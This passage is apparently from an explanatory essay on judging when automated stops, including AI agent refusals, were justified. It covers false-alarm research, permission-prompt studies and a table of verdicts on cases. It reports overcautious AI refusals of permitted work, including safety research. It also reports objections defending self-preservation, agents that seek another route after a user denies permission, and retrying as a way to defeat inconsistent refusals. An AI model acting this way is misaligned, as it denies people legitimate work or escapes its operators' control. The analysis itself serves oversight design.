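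Many of the stops described here involved a human slip, such as a dust cover left in an engine or a test network connected to the internet. An investigator will find such causes sooner if the people responsible can admit them safely. But more reports don't guarantee fewer accidents. Reason cites a Swedish workplace study in which a reporting scheme produced more suggestions for improvement but no significant fall in accidents.

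### What false alarms do to later decisions

The verdict on one stop also affects how operators respond to the next. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that engineers usually set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing a danger, so most alarms are false. Operators may then respond slowly or not at all, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

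Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, measured the effect with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge. The gauge went out of range in half of the 80 trials, and the student had to press a button when it did. One group had no alarm. The others had an alarm that was always right, one that missed 32 of the 40 failures, or one that caught every failure but also sounded in 32 of the 40 safe trials.

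| Group | Average response time when the gauge failed and the alarm sounded |
|---|---|
| Perfect alarm | 0.41 seconds |
| Alarm with many misses | 0.37 seconds |
| Alarm with many false alarms | 1.69 seconds |
| No alarm | 0.91 seconds (in equivalent trials) |

The alarm that gave many false alarms was right 40 times out of 72, or 56%. Students with this alarm responded to it more slowly than students with no alarm responded to the gauge. They still reacted to 93% of the real failures, but apparently only after checking the gauge themselves.

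These students also did worse at the joystick task while the alarm was silent. They had no reason to watch the gauge then, because their alarm never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to distrust the whole system. An agent that often stops without good reason could similarly lead its operator to check all its work, including the parts it does well.

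The size of the effect varies. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* describes a small laboratory experiment with far more failures than most real jobs. In one of the driving experiments in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people ignored the warnings whether or not they were fairly reliable. The paper also cites simulator studies in which drivers followed warnings about equally often despite different rates of false alarms. So 56% isn't a general threshold below which an alarm does more harm than good.

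Coding agents create a similar problem when they pause to ask permission. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of problems with agents. In 80 of those 105, users had approved actions automatically, some by switching off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the action would do.

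People can also approve harmful actions when asked about each one. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a design in which users wrote their own permission rules in advance. Under this design, agents carried out 148 actions that went beyond their task, and users had approved 133 of them when asked. Of the 140 rules, 114 only postponed the decision by requiring the agent to ask at the time. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust. An operator's long record of overriding stops is therefore poor evidence that the stops were wrong.

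### Overriding, retrying or accepting a stop

An operator who overrides a stop should have some evidence independent of the trigger about the danger, or a reason to think that stopping is more dangerous than continuing. Jenny Howard had both when she recommended inhibiting Challenger's engine limits. The override should cover only that one action. Letting the agent migrate one database without a backup is much safer than turning off its backup check permanently.

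Retrying can defeat the safeguard when refusals are inconsistent, like those Cloudflare saw. If the migration agent stops 88% of the time, five independent attempts give it a 47% chance of going ahead at least once. The operator may then take the attempt that went ahead as a sign that the earlier stops were mistakes. Retrying makes more sense after something relevant has changed, such as when someone has created a backup. If the operator only wants to know how consistent the agent is, the retries should run on a copy of the database.

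Accepting the stop is the best default when continuing could do permanent damage and waiting would do little harm. The operator should still confirm that the agent has stopped. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents are designed to look for another route after a user denies permission, which users may see as a serious breach of trust.

For each stop, it helps to record the trigger, the operator's decision and what a later check found. If operators override stops without checking them, they never learn which dangers were real and can go on believing indefinitely that the alarms are false. Checking even one in ten overridden stops, chosen at random, would give a fair estimate of how often the system is right. If few stops prove justified, the remedy is to improve the trigger or move the threshold, because telling operators to pay more attention won't make the alarms more accurate.

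### The cases compared

The verdicts below apply only to the stop or intervention itself. The actions of the system or its crew before or afterwards may deserve a different verdict.

| Case | Trigger | Verdict | Decisive evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 6, 1965 | False lift-off signal from a loose plug | Malfunction | The rocket had not moved, and tests showed that some plugs came out easily | Little |
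| STS-51-F, 1985 (in flight) | Two high temperature readings | Malfunction | Review of the engine data | Engineers called sensor failure only "probable" |
| Soyuz MS-10, 2018 | Booster collision | Sound caution | Physical damage to the rocket | Little |
| New Shepard NS-23, 2022 | Engine nozzle failure | Sound caution | Physical failure of the nozzle | Little |
| NEAR, 1998 | Sideways jolt at ignition | Miscalibration | A similar jolt in the normal 1997 burn | Why the recovery took so long |
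| Dragon, 2017 | Incorrect position data | Sound caution | The data really were wrong | How close the error came to causing harm |
| Air France 447, 2009 | Conflicting airspeeds | Sound caution | Flight recorders and earlier icing cases | Why the pilot kept pulling up |
| Qantas 72, 2008 | False angle-of-attack readings | Malfunction | Two other units worked normally, and the filter had a flaw | What caused the false readings |
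| Bilbao, 2001 | Gust close to the ground | Miscalibration | The sensors worked, but the computers limited the pilots' attempt to climb | How much protection would have been right |
| Garmin Autoland, 2025 | Apparently a loss of cabin pressure | Sound caution, provisionally | The operator's account | The exact condition that activated the system |
| Cyber-defence contest | Requests that resembled harmful ones | Unsettled between sound caution and miscalibration | Every request came from a legitimate defender | The true refusal rate, and how the models would treat attackers |
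| Mythos Preview at Cloudflare | Unclear | Miscalibration | The model later agreed to the same work on the same code | Whether the change mattered or the answers varied by chance |
| Refusals of safety research | Mainly the purpose of the research | Miscalibration, not firmly | Some refusals gave way without any new argument | Objections that defended self-preservation |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Less reasoning, lost reasoning and an instruction to be brief | Malfunction for the bug, miscalibration for the other two | Anthropic traced complaints to three changes | Many early stops came before or outside those changes |
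| Research model's stand-down | Recognition of a real company | Sound caution | The model never stopped in replays where the company looked fictitious | How often it would stop in longer replays |
| Opus 4.6's first attempt to quit | Unreachable target | Sound caution | The model had made its task impossible | Whether it would usually try to quit |
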